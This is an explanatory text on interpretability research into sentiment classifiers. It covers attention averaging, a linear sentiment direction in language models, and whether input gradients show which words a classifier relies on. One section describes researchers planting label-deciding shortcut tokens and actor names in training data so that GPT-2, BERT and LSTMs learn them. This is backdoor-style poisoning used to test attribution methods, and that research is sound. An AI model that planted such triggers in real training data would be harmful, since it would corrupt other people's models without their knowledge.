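Like recurrent networks, transformers respond strongly to class-indicative words and weakly to neutral ones. But a recurrent network adds each word's contribution to a running total, whereas attention in a transformer averages over the words, so writing "great" twice doesn't double the evidence. Large language models represent much of sentiment along a single direction, which resembles the line attractor of a review classifier. In one model, deleting this direction lowered accuracy on review sentences from 100 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

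### Attention averages over the words

A transformer keeps a vector for every token and updates it in each layer. An attention head compares the token's vector with those of the tokens it can attend to, and softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average vectors computed from those tokens. The layer adds this average to the token's old vector and applies a small feed-forward network. BERT-style classifiers predict the class from the first token's final vector. In GPT-style models, a token can't attend to later ones, so classifiers such as the one in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) predict the class from the last token.

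Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, describe this behavior with a simple model called SLALOM (softmax-linked additive log odds model). Each token has a value v, which is its score when it stands alone, and an importance s, which determines its share of the attention:

```
weight_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)
logit    = Σ_i weight_i × v_i
```

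The one-layer model in which Wu and colleagues studied trained embeddings has the same form.

Let "great" have v = 2 and s = 1, and let "the" have v = 0 and s = −1. In "the great", the two importances give e¹ = 2.72 and e⁻¹ = 0.37, so "great" gets 88 per cent of the attention and the logit is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. The next table compares SLALOM with a model that adds up the values:

| Text | SLALOM | Adding |
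|---|---|---|
| great | 2 | 2 |
| great great | 2 | 4 |
| the great | 1.76 | 2 |
| "great" with ten uses of "the" | 0.85 | 2 |

"The" has no valence, but it lowers the logit by taking attention away from "great", whereas a word with a weight of zero would not change a running total.

The averaging affects the model's confidence more than its choice of class. The SLALOM logit is the sum of e^s × v over all tokens, divided by the sum of e^s. The second sum is always positive, so the sign of the logit depends only on the first, which is a bag-of-words score where each word has the weight e^s × v. That weight is 5.4 for "great" and 0 for "the". SLALOM therefore always picks the same class as a bag-of-words model with these weights. But if all words are equally important, a review with two positive words and one negative word gets the same logit as a review with twenty positive and ten negative.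 A running total would be ten times as high for the longer review.

### Why transformers have trouble adding

Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer without position information can't compute a sum of word weights, except in trivial cases such as a constant output. Their proof uses texts that repeat one token. Every token enters the first layer with the same vector, and attention averages these vectors, which gives the same result however many there are. The tokens therefore leave the layer with identical vectors, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The output for "great" must then equal the output for "great great great", whereas a sum of word weights would triple.

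This argument fails for real transformers because they receive position information. It also fails when the text starts with a special token. Suppose such a token has v = 0 and s = 1. Then k copies of "great" give a logit of 2k/(k + 1), which is 1 for one copy, 1.33 for two and 1.5 for three. The logit now grows with the number of copies, but each copy adds less than the last and the logit never reaches 2. To recover a true sum, later parts of the network would have to undo the softmax. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size can't learn to do this for every possible text, because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. This is a practical argument that the proof doesn't cover.

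They tested it on ordinary transformers with position information. They generated texts of about 15 words from a vocabulary of ten, gave each word a fixed weight between −1.5 and 1.5, and drew each text's label using the sum of its word weights as the logit. The word "perfect" had a weight of 1.5, so a text of ten copies should get a logit of 15. The transformers they trained (BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2) gave almost the same output for any number of copies, and adding layers didn't help. A two-layer feed-forward network without attention learned the sum well.

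This test is demanding because texts made up only of "perfect" would almost never occur in the training data, but the feed-forward network passed it. Leemann and colleagues also fitted simple models to the outputs of BERT and GPT-2. SLALOM matched these outputs closely, but an additive model did not, even with a separate weight for each word at each position, which gave it 15 times as many parameters as SLALOM.

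### Values and importances in trained classifiers

Texts of one or two words are enough to find a SLALOM model's scores. The output for a single word is that word's value, which is 2 for "great" and 0 for "the". The output for "the great" is 1.76, so the weight on "great" must be 0.88, and the difference between the two words' importances is the logarithm of 0.88/0.12, or about 2. For a vocabulary of n words, this takes n single words and n − 1 pairs. Real transformers follow SLALOM only approximately, which makes this procedure unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fitted the scores to many random pairs of words instead.

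They did this for BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. In 100 test reviews, they compared the scores with the weights of a Naive Bayes classifier, a bag-of-words model that takes its weights directly from word counts. The average rank correlation was 0.64 for the values and 0.34 for the importances. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The values of fine-tuned transformers resemble bag-of-words weights, but far from perfectly. In one review, positive and negative words both had high importance but values of opposite sign. "The" had a positive value but very little importance compared with other words.

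For some Yelp reviews, people had marked the words that showed whether the review was positive or negative. Leemann and colleagues measured how often a marked word scored higher than an unmarked one, where chance would give 0.5. The rate was 0.724 for importance and 0.716 for the size of the value. They conclude that importance predicts human attention better, but the difference is smaller than the standard errors of about 0.01.

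The clearest support for SLALOM comes from a word-deletion test. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from a text, SLALOM predicted the change in the classifier's output with up to 70 per cent less squared error than the next-best method. They fitted SLALOM separately to each text, so a word's value and importance could differ from one review to the next. The result therefore shows that weighted averaging describes these classifiers well near a given text, but not that one list of scores would work for the whole vocabulary.

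Like a bag-of-words model, SLALOM ignores word order. Shuffling the words has little effect on many sentiment predictions, which suggests that ignoring order is often a reasonable approximation. But unlike a transformer, SLALOM can't change what "good" contributes when it follows "not".

Averaging may describe step-by-step models less well. Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer, reads a text in order and carries a state from token to token, much as a recurrent network does. On the Yelp reviews, the importance scores for a Mamba model predicted the marked words worse than chance, at 0.44, compared with 0.71 for BLOOM, a transformer with 7.1 billion parameters. The values for Mamba still predicted them better than chance, at 0.62. This is only one model, but the result is what we would expect if the words in Mamba don't compete for a fixed amount of attention.

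### A sentiment direction in language models

A fine-tuned classifier learns its task from labels, whereas a large language model learns to predict text and can classify a review when prompted. Researchers use two kinds of experiment to study how a large language model represents sentiment. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. If it is accurate, the vectors contain information about sentiment, but the model may not use it. An intervention changes the vectors while the model is running and measures the effect on its answer. Neither experiment shows what a classifier fine-tuned from the same model would use, because fine-tuning can change the vectors, as it did for "Spielberg".

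In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, the published version of their study of phrases such as "never fail", Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) took a model's vectors for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives in sentences like "I thought this movie was incredible". An algorithm split these vectors into two groups without using labels, and the line between the groups' centers gave a sentiment direction. The researchers then took the 0.1 per cent of tokens in ordinary web text that lay furthest toward each end of this direction in GPT-2 small. GPT-4's sentiment labels matched the direction for over 90 per cent of these tokens. Most words in the wide middle range were neutral, as they are along the readout direction of a review network.

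They then tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. They took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and exchanged only the component along the direction, leaving the rest of each vector unchanged. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped in Pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, at the most effective layer:

| How they found the direction | Template reviews | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
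|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Two groups, no labels | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Logistic regression probe | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Optimized to change the answers | 100.0 | 53.5 |

The optimized direction was found using only template reviews, yet it flipped more than half the answers on real ones, while the probe's direction flipped a sixth. In a larger Pythia model, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.86 in the first layer, so a direction can be close to the most effective one and still change far fewer answers. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge the risk that optimization finds a direction that pushes the model into states it would never reach by itself.

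Deleting the optimized direction tests whether classification depends on it. Tigges and colleagues selected Treebank sentences with at least one comma that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Replacing the component along the direction with its average, for every token in every layer, lowered accuracy to 62 per cent. On 2,000 longer IMDB reviews, removing the component lowered accuracy from 100 to 57 per cent. Deleting random directions changed Treebank accuracy by less than 1 per cent, but this is a weak control for the same reason it was when the modifier subspace was deleted.

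### Partial summaries at commas

When Tigges and colleagues deleted the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy on the Treebank fell to 82 per cent, a drop nearly half as large as when they deleted it everywhere. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have stored information about the preceding words there. Replacing the whole vector at each comma with an average comma vector lowered accuracy to 81 per cent, so nearly all the information at the commas that the model used for this task lay along the sentiment direction.

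They measured this more precisely with short stories in which Jack either loves or hates parties, and the model had to predict how he feels at one. They kept the attention weights fixed and swapped information between the two versions. Swapping it at phrases such as "Jack loves parties" reduced the model's preference for the right kind of feeling by 38 per cent, swapping it only at the commas and periods reduced it by 37 per cent, and swapping it everywhere reduced it by 75 per cent. About half of the effect therefore passed through the punctuation.

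The periods' effect relative to the phrases grew with the distance between the preference and the question. The periods had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases with no extra text in between, and 1.15 times with 22 irrelevant tokens.

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can use any earlier vector, but this transformer also builds summaries as it processes the text. It stores several summaries at different positions in the text, and attention combines them when the model produces its answer.

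### Where context enters

If a language model first looks up the sentiment of single words and then corrects it for context, the two steps should happen in different layers. The "never fail" examples in GPT-2 small suggest this order.

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, looked for the two steps in the 12 layers of the same model, using activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one sentence into the processing of another. When the sentences differed in one sentiment word, patching at that word's position had the largest effect in the first four layers. The effect also varied much less between contexts in those layers than in later ones. For 8,000 pairs that involved negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and other changes, the last four layers accounted for 46 per cent of the total effect, the middle four for 39 per cent and the first four for 15 per cent. Hatua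 had expected context to matter most in the middle layers, but concludes that the model adds it late.

The early result is partly a consequence of the method. Copying a word's entire vector before the first layer is the same as replacing the word, so the effect there has to be large. By the later layers, attention has already copied some of the word's information to other positions, which the patch doesn't change.

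The late-layer result has a similar problem, because Hatua measured the effects with a probe on the model's final layer, and patching the last layers changes the probe's input almost directly. The 8,000 pairs also included simple swaps such as "incredible" for "abysmal", and these too had their largest effect in the last layer, although no context had changed. The experiments therefore fit the idea that the model processes words first and context later, but they don't establish that the late layers specialize in context.

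*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) used probes on Llama models and found that positive and negative sentiment was easiest to detect in the middle layers, and specific emotions in the early ones. This differs from Hatua's result but doesn't contradict it, because the layer where a probe can best detect sentiment need not be the layer where a change most affects the output. The study also found that the last token's vector, the usual summary of a sentence, worked less well than a combination of the averages, maxima and minima over all tokens. That would make sense if sentiment information is spread over several positions, as in the comma experiments.

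*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that bad news takes effect in earlier layers than good news. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, patching in "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program" had the most effect 14 to 27 per cent of the way through the layers, while the version with "accepted" had the most effect at 53 to 66 per cent. If this is right, these models don't represent positive and negative sentiment simply as two ends of one scale.

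But the evidence for the negative half is weak. Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer with the largest change in a score that is high for positive words, and bad news should lower this score. If the program compared signed changes rather than absolute ones, it would have picked a layer where bad news had hardly any effect. Adding the good-news direction to neutral prompts raised the score in nearly all cases, but adding the bad-news direction gave inconsistent results, and in the Llama model it had the opposite of the expected effect.

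### Sentiment beyond one direction

Texts with opposite sentiment differ in more than one direction, even when they describe the same event. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 3,536 short texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each event had a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o wrote each outcome in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and in four other versions for different audiences, including specialists and children. For each matching pair, the researchers subtracted the studied model's vector for the negative text from its vector for the positive one.

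Averaging these differences over 155 events gave a shared sentiment direction. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference over 33 other events pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.98. But for a typical single pair, the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference, and removing it left 83 to 91 per cent of the length.

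Both results can be true because averaging cancels what differs between events. Suppose each difference has length 1 and 20 per cent of its squared length lies along the shared direction. The part along that direction has length 0.45 and the rest has length 0.89. If the rest varies independently between events, averaging over 33 events shrinks it to about 0.16 (0.89/√33) and leaves the 0.45 unchanged. The average then has a cosine of about 0.94 with the shared direction. A high cosine between averages is therefore weak evidence that one direction describes a single text well.

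Part of the remainder depended on tone and audience. Du and colleagues could identify both the tone and the audience of a pair from an unseen event more accurately than with shuffled labels. They found a three-dimensional subspace for each factor. Deleting a factor's subspace reduced the measures of that factor to between 46 and 64 per cent of their original level, while deleting random subspaces had almost no effect.

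These deletions changed Du and colleagues' measurements of the vectors, not the model's answers. To test behavior, they removed any component along the shared sentiment direction from the tone directions, then added the tone directions to Llama while it wrote. In 92.8 per cent of 608 blind comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the altered text as a match for the target tone. The good or bad outcome stayed the same in 150 of 152 texts. Llama can therefore vary tone almost independently of sentiment.

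The figure of 83 to 91 per cent includes differences in content, so it is not the share of sentiment that one direction misses. A sentence about a clear message differs in content as well as sentiment from one about a confusing message that made people wait. In a classifier with two classes and one readout vector, directions at right angles to that vector do not affect the logit. They could matter for finer distinctions, though. The contrast between enthusiastic and restrained, for instance, resembles the intensity dimension in the star-rating networks.

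A single direction can still give useful sentiment scores. In *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025) computed one from 204 positive and 168 negative sentences, using a small sentence-embedding model. The direction's scores for English and Danish literature had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, about the same as the 0.63 between individual raters.

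### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Some interventions test a probe rather than the model's own answer. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing a valence direction from three language models lowered accuracy on SST-2, the two-class Treebank, far more than removing random directions, which lowered it by at most 0.88 points. This accuracy was measured with a logistic regression probe trained on the unaltered vectors. Removing a direction that the probe relies on will harm the probe whether or not the language model uses that direction. The result therefore shows only that the direction contains much of the sentiment information that the probe uses.

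Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured both. Their starting point was the finding of Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts. Khan and colleagues computed directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, in two small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They used labeled Reddit comments for this and then tested the directions on the sentiment of 6,347 tweets. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

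| Method | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on seven random directions | 53.1 | 54.2 |
| Probe on the emotion directions | 88.7 | 90.7 |
| Probe on the whole vector | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| Model's own answer | 85.9 | 89.8 |

The emotion directions contain most of the sentiment information that a probe can find, and probes on them were more accurate than the models' own answers. Both models therefore contained sentiment information that their answers did not fully reflect. On SST-2, probes on the emotion directions reached 82 and 79 per cent accuracy for the two models, and probes on the whole vector reached 89 and 91 per cent.

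To see how much the models depend on these directions, Khan and colleagues removed them and compared the models' own answers on 600 tweets before and after. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points for the smaller model and 9.7 for the larger one, while removing seven random directions lowered it by less than a point. But the comparison was unfair because removing the emotion directions changed the vectors much more. The emotion directions contained 4.7 and 8.1 per cent of the vectors' squared length, and the random ones only 0.8 and 0.35 per cent.

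They therefore repeated the test, removing only part of the emotion component so that the changes were equal in size. The loss was 2.4 and 1.1 points greater than for random directions. On SST-2 it was only 0.7 and 0.6 points greater, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A probe could predict sentiment from these directions with about 80 per cent accuracy on SST-2, but changing them had almost no more effect on the models' answers than an equal-sized change to random directions.

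This stricter test has a fairer control, but it probably understates how much the models rely on the directions because it leaves most of the component in place. The squared length of the change is proportional to the square of the fraction removed, so matching 4.7 per cent to 0.8 per cent means removing only about 40 per cent of the component in the smaller model. The corresponding figure for the larger model is about 20 per cent. Full removal measures the total effect of the directions, but without a fair control. A matched control for full removal could use a random subspace that contains as much of the vectors' variation as the emotion directions do.

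Adding directions to the vectors also gave different results from probing. Khan and colleagues subtracted the negative emotion directions from the positive ones to get a single valence direction. Adding this raw direction to the vectors affected the models' answers less than the most effective of 50 random directions did. After they removed the main pattern found in neutral text, the effect on tweets was about three to four times as large and exceeded that of every random direction. Removing the same pattern slightly lowered the accuracy of the emotion probes, however. A probe can learn to subtract a pattern that all eight emotion scores share, but adding the raw direction to the model also adds that pattern.

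Finally, they trained a small classifier to correct the models' answers. For the 3B model, moving the cut-off between "positive" and "negative" alone raised accuracy on tweets from 89.8 to 92.5 per cent, and adding the emotion scores raised it to 94.0. For the 0.5B model, a new cut-off made no difference, but the emotion scores raised accuracy from 85.9 to 92.1 per cent. Much of the information the larger model failed to use was therefore already in its output but was lost because the cut-off was badly placed, while the smaller model's unused information was only in its internal vectors. The benefit shrank on 20,000 Amazon reviews that were not in the correction classifiers' training data. There, compared with a new cut-off alone, the emotion scores added 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points for the smaller model and almost nothing for the larger one.

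## Do input gradients show which words a classifier relies on?

An input gradient is the vector of derivatives of a class's logit with respect to one word's embedding. To highlight the words behind a prediction, researchers reduce each gradient to a single score, and the best way to do this differs between networks. When researchers planted label-deciding tokens in training data, scoring words by gradient length identified those tokens almost perfectly in BERT but much less reliably in an LSTM. Scoring by the dot product of gradient and embedding worked well in the LSTM and badly in BERT. On current language models, the best results come from methods that change how the gradient passes through attention and normalization layers.

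### The gradient in an idealized network

In the linear approximation of a two-class recurrent network, the word at position t of a T-word text contributes w · (J_rec)^(T−t) J_inp x_t to the logit, where w is the readout vector. Its gradient is therefore:

`gradient_t = J_inpᵀ (J_recᵀ)^(T−t) w`

The word's own embedding, x_t, does not appear in this formula. If the network has one slow mode with an eigenvalue close to 1, the position soon drops out as well:

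`gradient_t ≈ (w · r_1) J_inpᵀ ℓ_1`

Every word except the last few then has nearly the same gradient.

The earlier example network had an input Jacobian with the rows (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.5, −0.3), a readout vector of (1, −1) and a left eigenvector ℓ_1 of (1, −0.5). The factor w · r_1 was 1. Far from the end of a text, the two entries of the gradient are:

```
0.6 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.85
0.2 × 1 + (−0.3) × (−0.5) = 0.35
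```

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Gradient · embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | (−2, −1) | (0.85, 0.35) | 0.92 | −2.05 |
| the | (1, −2) | (0.85, 0.35) | 0.92 | +0.15 |
| awesome | (1, 3) | (0.85, 0.35) | 0.92 | +1.90 |

The gradient's length is the same for "awful" and "the", but the dot product equals each word's lasting contribution to the logit. The length varies only with position. The last word of a text has the gradient (1.1, 0.5), whose length is 1.21, so ranking words by length would put a final "the" above an earlier "awful".

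The gradient's length also depends on the coordinates of the embeddings. The earlier change of coordinates, which multiplied the first number of every embedding by 5 and halved the second, left all predictions the same. After this change, the gradient is (0.17, 0.70), with length 0.72. Its dot product with the new embedding of "awful", (−10, −0.5), is still −2.05.

This is a derivation for an idealized network, not a measurement. It assumes both Jacobians stay constant throughout the text, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that they depend on the state around which one linearizes.

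### Three ways to score a word

The **gradient norm** is the length of the gradient. It is never negative, so it can't show which class a word supports.

**Gradient times input** is the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding. It estimates how much the logit would fall if a vector of zeros replaced that embedding. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study the internals of language models rediscovered this method and renamed it attribution patching.

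**Integrated gradients** use more than one gradient. The method starts from a baseline b that stands for a missing word, such as a vector of zeros or the embedding of a mask token, and moves in a straight line to the actual embedding x:

`score = (x − b) · average gradient along the line from b to x`

Programs usually approximate the average with about 100 points. With enough points, the scores of all the words add up to the difference between the text's logit and the baseline's logit. In a linear network, the gradient is the same everywhere on the line, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline equal gradient times input.

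The two methods differ when a network saturates, meaning that its output barely changes when its input does. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the parameters of several small LSTMs by hand, so their workings were known in advance. One decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Each a raises a counter by about 0.46, each b lowers it by the same amount, and the output is the tanh of the counter.

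This counter is very close to the idealized network. Its gradient is the same multiple of (1, −1) at every position of a string, regardless of the letter there, so the gradient norm is the same for a and b. Gradient times input gives the two letters opposite signs because their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Hao found that both gradient times input and integrated gradients gave the correct signs.

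A string of twenty a's brings the counter to about 9.2, where tanh is almost flat. Gradient times input therefore gives each letter a score below one ten-millionth, although the letters are the only reason for the answer. Integrated gradients give each letter 0.05, because the output rises from 0 to almost 1 along the line from the baseline to the input, and the method divides that rise equally among the twenty letters.

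Even with simple networks, the methods were not reliable on harder tasks. In one task, a string such as "aacb" is positive because it has an a somewhere before a b. Hao built two networks that solve this task perfectly in different ways. The methods highlighted the irrelevant c or missed one of the a's in at least one of the networks.

### Planting the answer in the training data

Hand-built networks may behave differently from trained ones, but with a trained network nobody knows which words it really uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got around this by adding artificial tokens that determined the label. They used three two-class datasets: SST-2, IMDB, and a collection of Wikipedia comments in which 9 per cent are toxic. The planted signals, or shortcuts, were of three kinds:

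- **Single token:** one of two new tokens gives the label away.
- **Token in context:** the new token counts only if a further special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** two new tokens are both present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The researchers enlarged each dataset by 20 per cent with examples that contained a shortcut, then trained a bidirectional LSTM (which also reads the text backwards) and BERT on the result. On test texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, these networks were at least 99.7 per cent accurate. Networks trained on the original data scored 50 per cent on the same texts, so the planted shortcut tokens must have determined the other networks' predictions.

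The table gives each method's precision, the share of its top-scoring tokens that were planted. Precision is based on the top token for single-token shortcuts and the top two for the others. The ranges cover the three datasets. The table includes LIME, which estimates each word's importance by hiding random words, for comparison.

| Network and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
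|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients (zero baseline) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients (mask baseline) | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
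| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

The LSTM results only partly fit the derivation. As predicted, gradient times input always ranked a single planted token first. But the gradient norm, which the derivation predicted would be useless, scored 0.95 on SST-2 and 1.00 on IMDB, and failed only on the toxic comments, where it scored 0.37. This is probably because an LSTM computes its gates from the current word as well as from its memory, so a decisive word can open the gates and enlarge the input Jacobian at its own position. That cannot happen in the idealized network. With two planted tokens, the gradient norm's precision was about 0.5, as it would be if it usually found one of the two.

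In BERT the order of the methods is reversed. Bastings and colleagues suspect that its residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make the gradients less noisy. They don't explain why gradient times input does so badly, but BERT's first step may be part of the reason. It adds a position vector to each word's embedding and rescales the sum to a standard size. If it rescaled the embedding alone, halving an embedding would not change the output, so the gradient would be at right angles to the embedding and their dot product would be zero for every word. The position vector keeps the dot product from being exactly zero, but much of it could still be lost.

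Small choices in how the gradients were used had large effects. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, reduced precision from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. Integrated gradients with a padding token as the baseline had a precision on SST-2 of 0.79 for single tokens but 0.14 for ordered pairs. With a zero baseline, the scores for BERT were identical to those of gradient times input on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

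These results come from a single training run per network. The planted tokens determined the label, so they were far stronger evidence than an ordinary word. The test therefore shows which methods find a decisive word, but not how well they rank words that give weaker evidence, such as "adequate" and "loud".

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* used more natural words, the names of actors. The researchers inserted one actor's name only into positive training reviews and another's only into negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify reviews. When the names appeared in 0.3 per cent of the training data, putting the name from the negative reviews into positive test reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84 to 54 per cent. The researchers also checked how well each method's scores separated this name from random names in the same reviews. Integrated gradients did worse than both LIME and a new method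 that traces the output of individual attention heads back to words. The study did not test the gradient norm.

### Earlier tests with human readers

Before researchers used planted shortcuts, they often compared word scores with human judgments. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova et al. (2020) used film reviews, tweets and sentence pairs in which people had marked the words that justified the label. They scored the words with several methods in a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, and measured how quickly performance fell as they masked the highest-scoring words. Gradient-based methods did best overall.

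However, agreement with people is weak evidence about which words a classifier relies on. If a network relies on "Spielberg", that word should get a high score, even though a human reader would not mark it. The quality of the annotations is also uncertain. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) found that ERASER, a widely used collection of annotated datasets, includes information about the annotators for only three of its seven datasets.

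*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) had already cast doubt on word scores with a different experiment. The researchers repeatedly removed the word with the lowest gradient times input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Questions about a passage shrank to an average of 2.3 words and often made no sense, even though the remaining words should have been the important ones. For example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 32 on the shortened questions, compared with 81 on the full ones.

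Feng and colleagues report that removing each word in turn and measuring the actual change in confidence selected the same words as the gradient did, so the gradient did not cause this problem. They attribute it to the models, which had never learned to be uncertain about meaningless input. After they trained the models to be unsure about such fragments, the average length of the shortened questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

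Their models answered questions and compared sentences, and all of them predate today's language models. By contrast, if a classifier only added up the evidence from each word, removing the lowest-scoring words from a negative review would eventually leave a word like "awful", which is a fair summary of the evidence.

Feng and colleagues also found that the importance of the remaining words could shift abruptly. In one question, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. This can't happen in the idealized network, where each word's contribution doesn't depend on the other words.

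### Why real networks differ from the idealized one

When words interact, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose that "good" normally adds 1 to a logit but subtracts 0.35 after "not", as in the tanh example in the section on modifiers. Let n and g be 1 if "not" and "good" are present and 0 otherwise:

`logit = g − 1.35 × n × g`

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
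| Gradient times input | −1.35 | −0.35 | −1.70 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.675 | +0.325 | −0.35 |

Gradient times input gives the correct effect of removing either word alone, but it counts the interaction between them twice, so the scores don't add up to the logit. Integrated gradients split the interaction between the two words, so their scores do add up. As a result, "good" counts against the positive class under gradient times input but in favor of it under integrated gradients.

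Attention causes a similar problem. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the example of three positions with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, which produce an output of 1. Lowering the attention score of the first position moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output doesn't change. The derivative with respect to each score is zero, even though lowering both scores together would change the output. They proved that this derivative is always close to zero when the positions with substantial weight all contribute about equally. In a review that calls a film "awful" twice, the part of the gradient that passes through the attention scores could therefore nearly vanish for both words, although the part that passes through the values remains.

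Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found it in every text they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 occurrences per text, depending on the model and dataset.

A final difficulty is that a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to a word's embedding, whereas people edit text by deleting or replacing whole words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that gradient methods therefore mispredict the effects of edits. It also proposes that a score should count as faithful only if the model's training covered the altered inputs that define the score. Few classifiers meet this condition when the score is defined by replacing a word's embedding with zeros.

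Tests that blank out a word have the same problem. If the classifier's confidence then drops, the cause could be the missing evidence or the strangeness of the new text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on whether the researcher masks or replaces the words, so methods can be compared only when the words are changed in the same way.

### Which methods hold up on current models?

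Simple gradient methods have mostly done poorly in deletion tests on transformers. Leemann and colleagues deleted words from film reviews in order of the scores each method gave them, using the same fine-tuned transformers as in their tests of SLALOM. On their measure, where lower is better, plain gradients averaged 0.54 and integrated gradients 0.50. SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, scored 0.03. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network by special rules instead of ordinary derivatives, scored 0.04.

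Edin and colleagues tested seven language models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, on tasks that included film reviews, tweets and hate speech. Their own method, GIM, makes three changes to the computation of gradients. It spreads the attention weights more evenly, holds the scaling factor in normalization layers constant, and halves the gradient where two quantities that depend on the same input multiply each other. AttnLRP is a version of relevance propagation for transformers. The table shows how much confidence the models lost on film reviews when the researchers removed the highest-scoring words, so higher is better:

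| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| AttnLRP | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.78 | not available |
| GIM | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

AttnLRP and GIM were consistently good, while integrated gradients ranged from nearly as good to useless. There were exceptions on other data, such as tweets, where gradient times input scored 0.73 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, slightly above GIM's 0.72 and AttnLRP's 0.66.

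Normalization seems to be an important source of error, but not in every model. When Edin and colleagues stopped holding the scaling factor constant, GIM's score on film reviews fell from 0.78 to 0.49 for the smaller Llama model but rose from 0.76 to 0.88 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared a partly different set of methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the highest-scoring words with zeros in one test and all the other words in a second. A good method should produce a low probability for the right answer in the first test and a high one in the second. On IMDB reviews, the difference between the two was 0.1 for plain gradients, 1.7 for gradient times input and 11.1 for integrated gradients, compared with 1.5 for random scores. Their own method, which also passes a target back through the network by modified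 rules, reached 30.2. They did not test AttnLRP or GIM.

Most of these methods did much better on questions about a paragraph, where the answer depends on a short passage. Gradient times input scored 29.2, integrated gradients 61.6 and the new method 74.8, compared with 1.8 for random scores. Only plain gradients did worse than random, at −3.3. Jantsch and colleagues attribute the difference to reviews spreading their sentiment over many words. The recurrent networks computed a running total of many weak signals, so these scores work worst in a case that is typical for sentiment classifiers.

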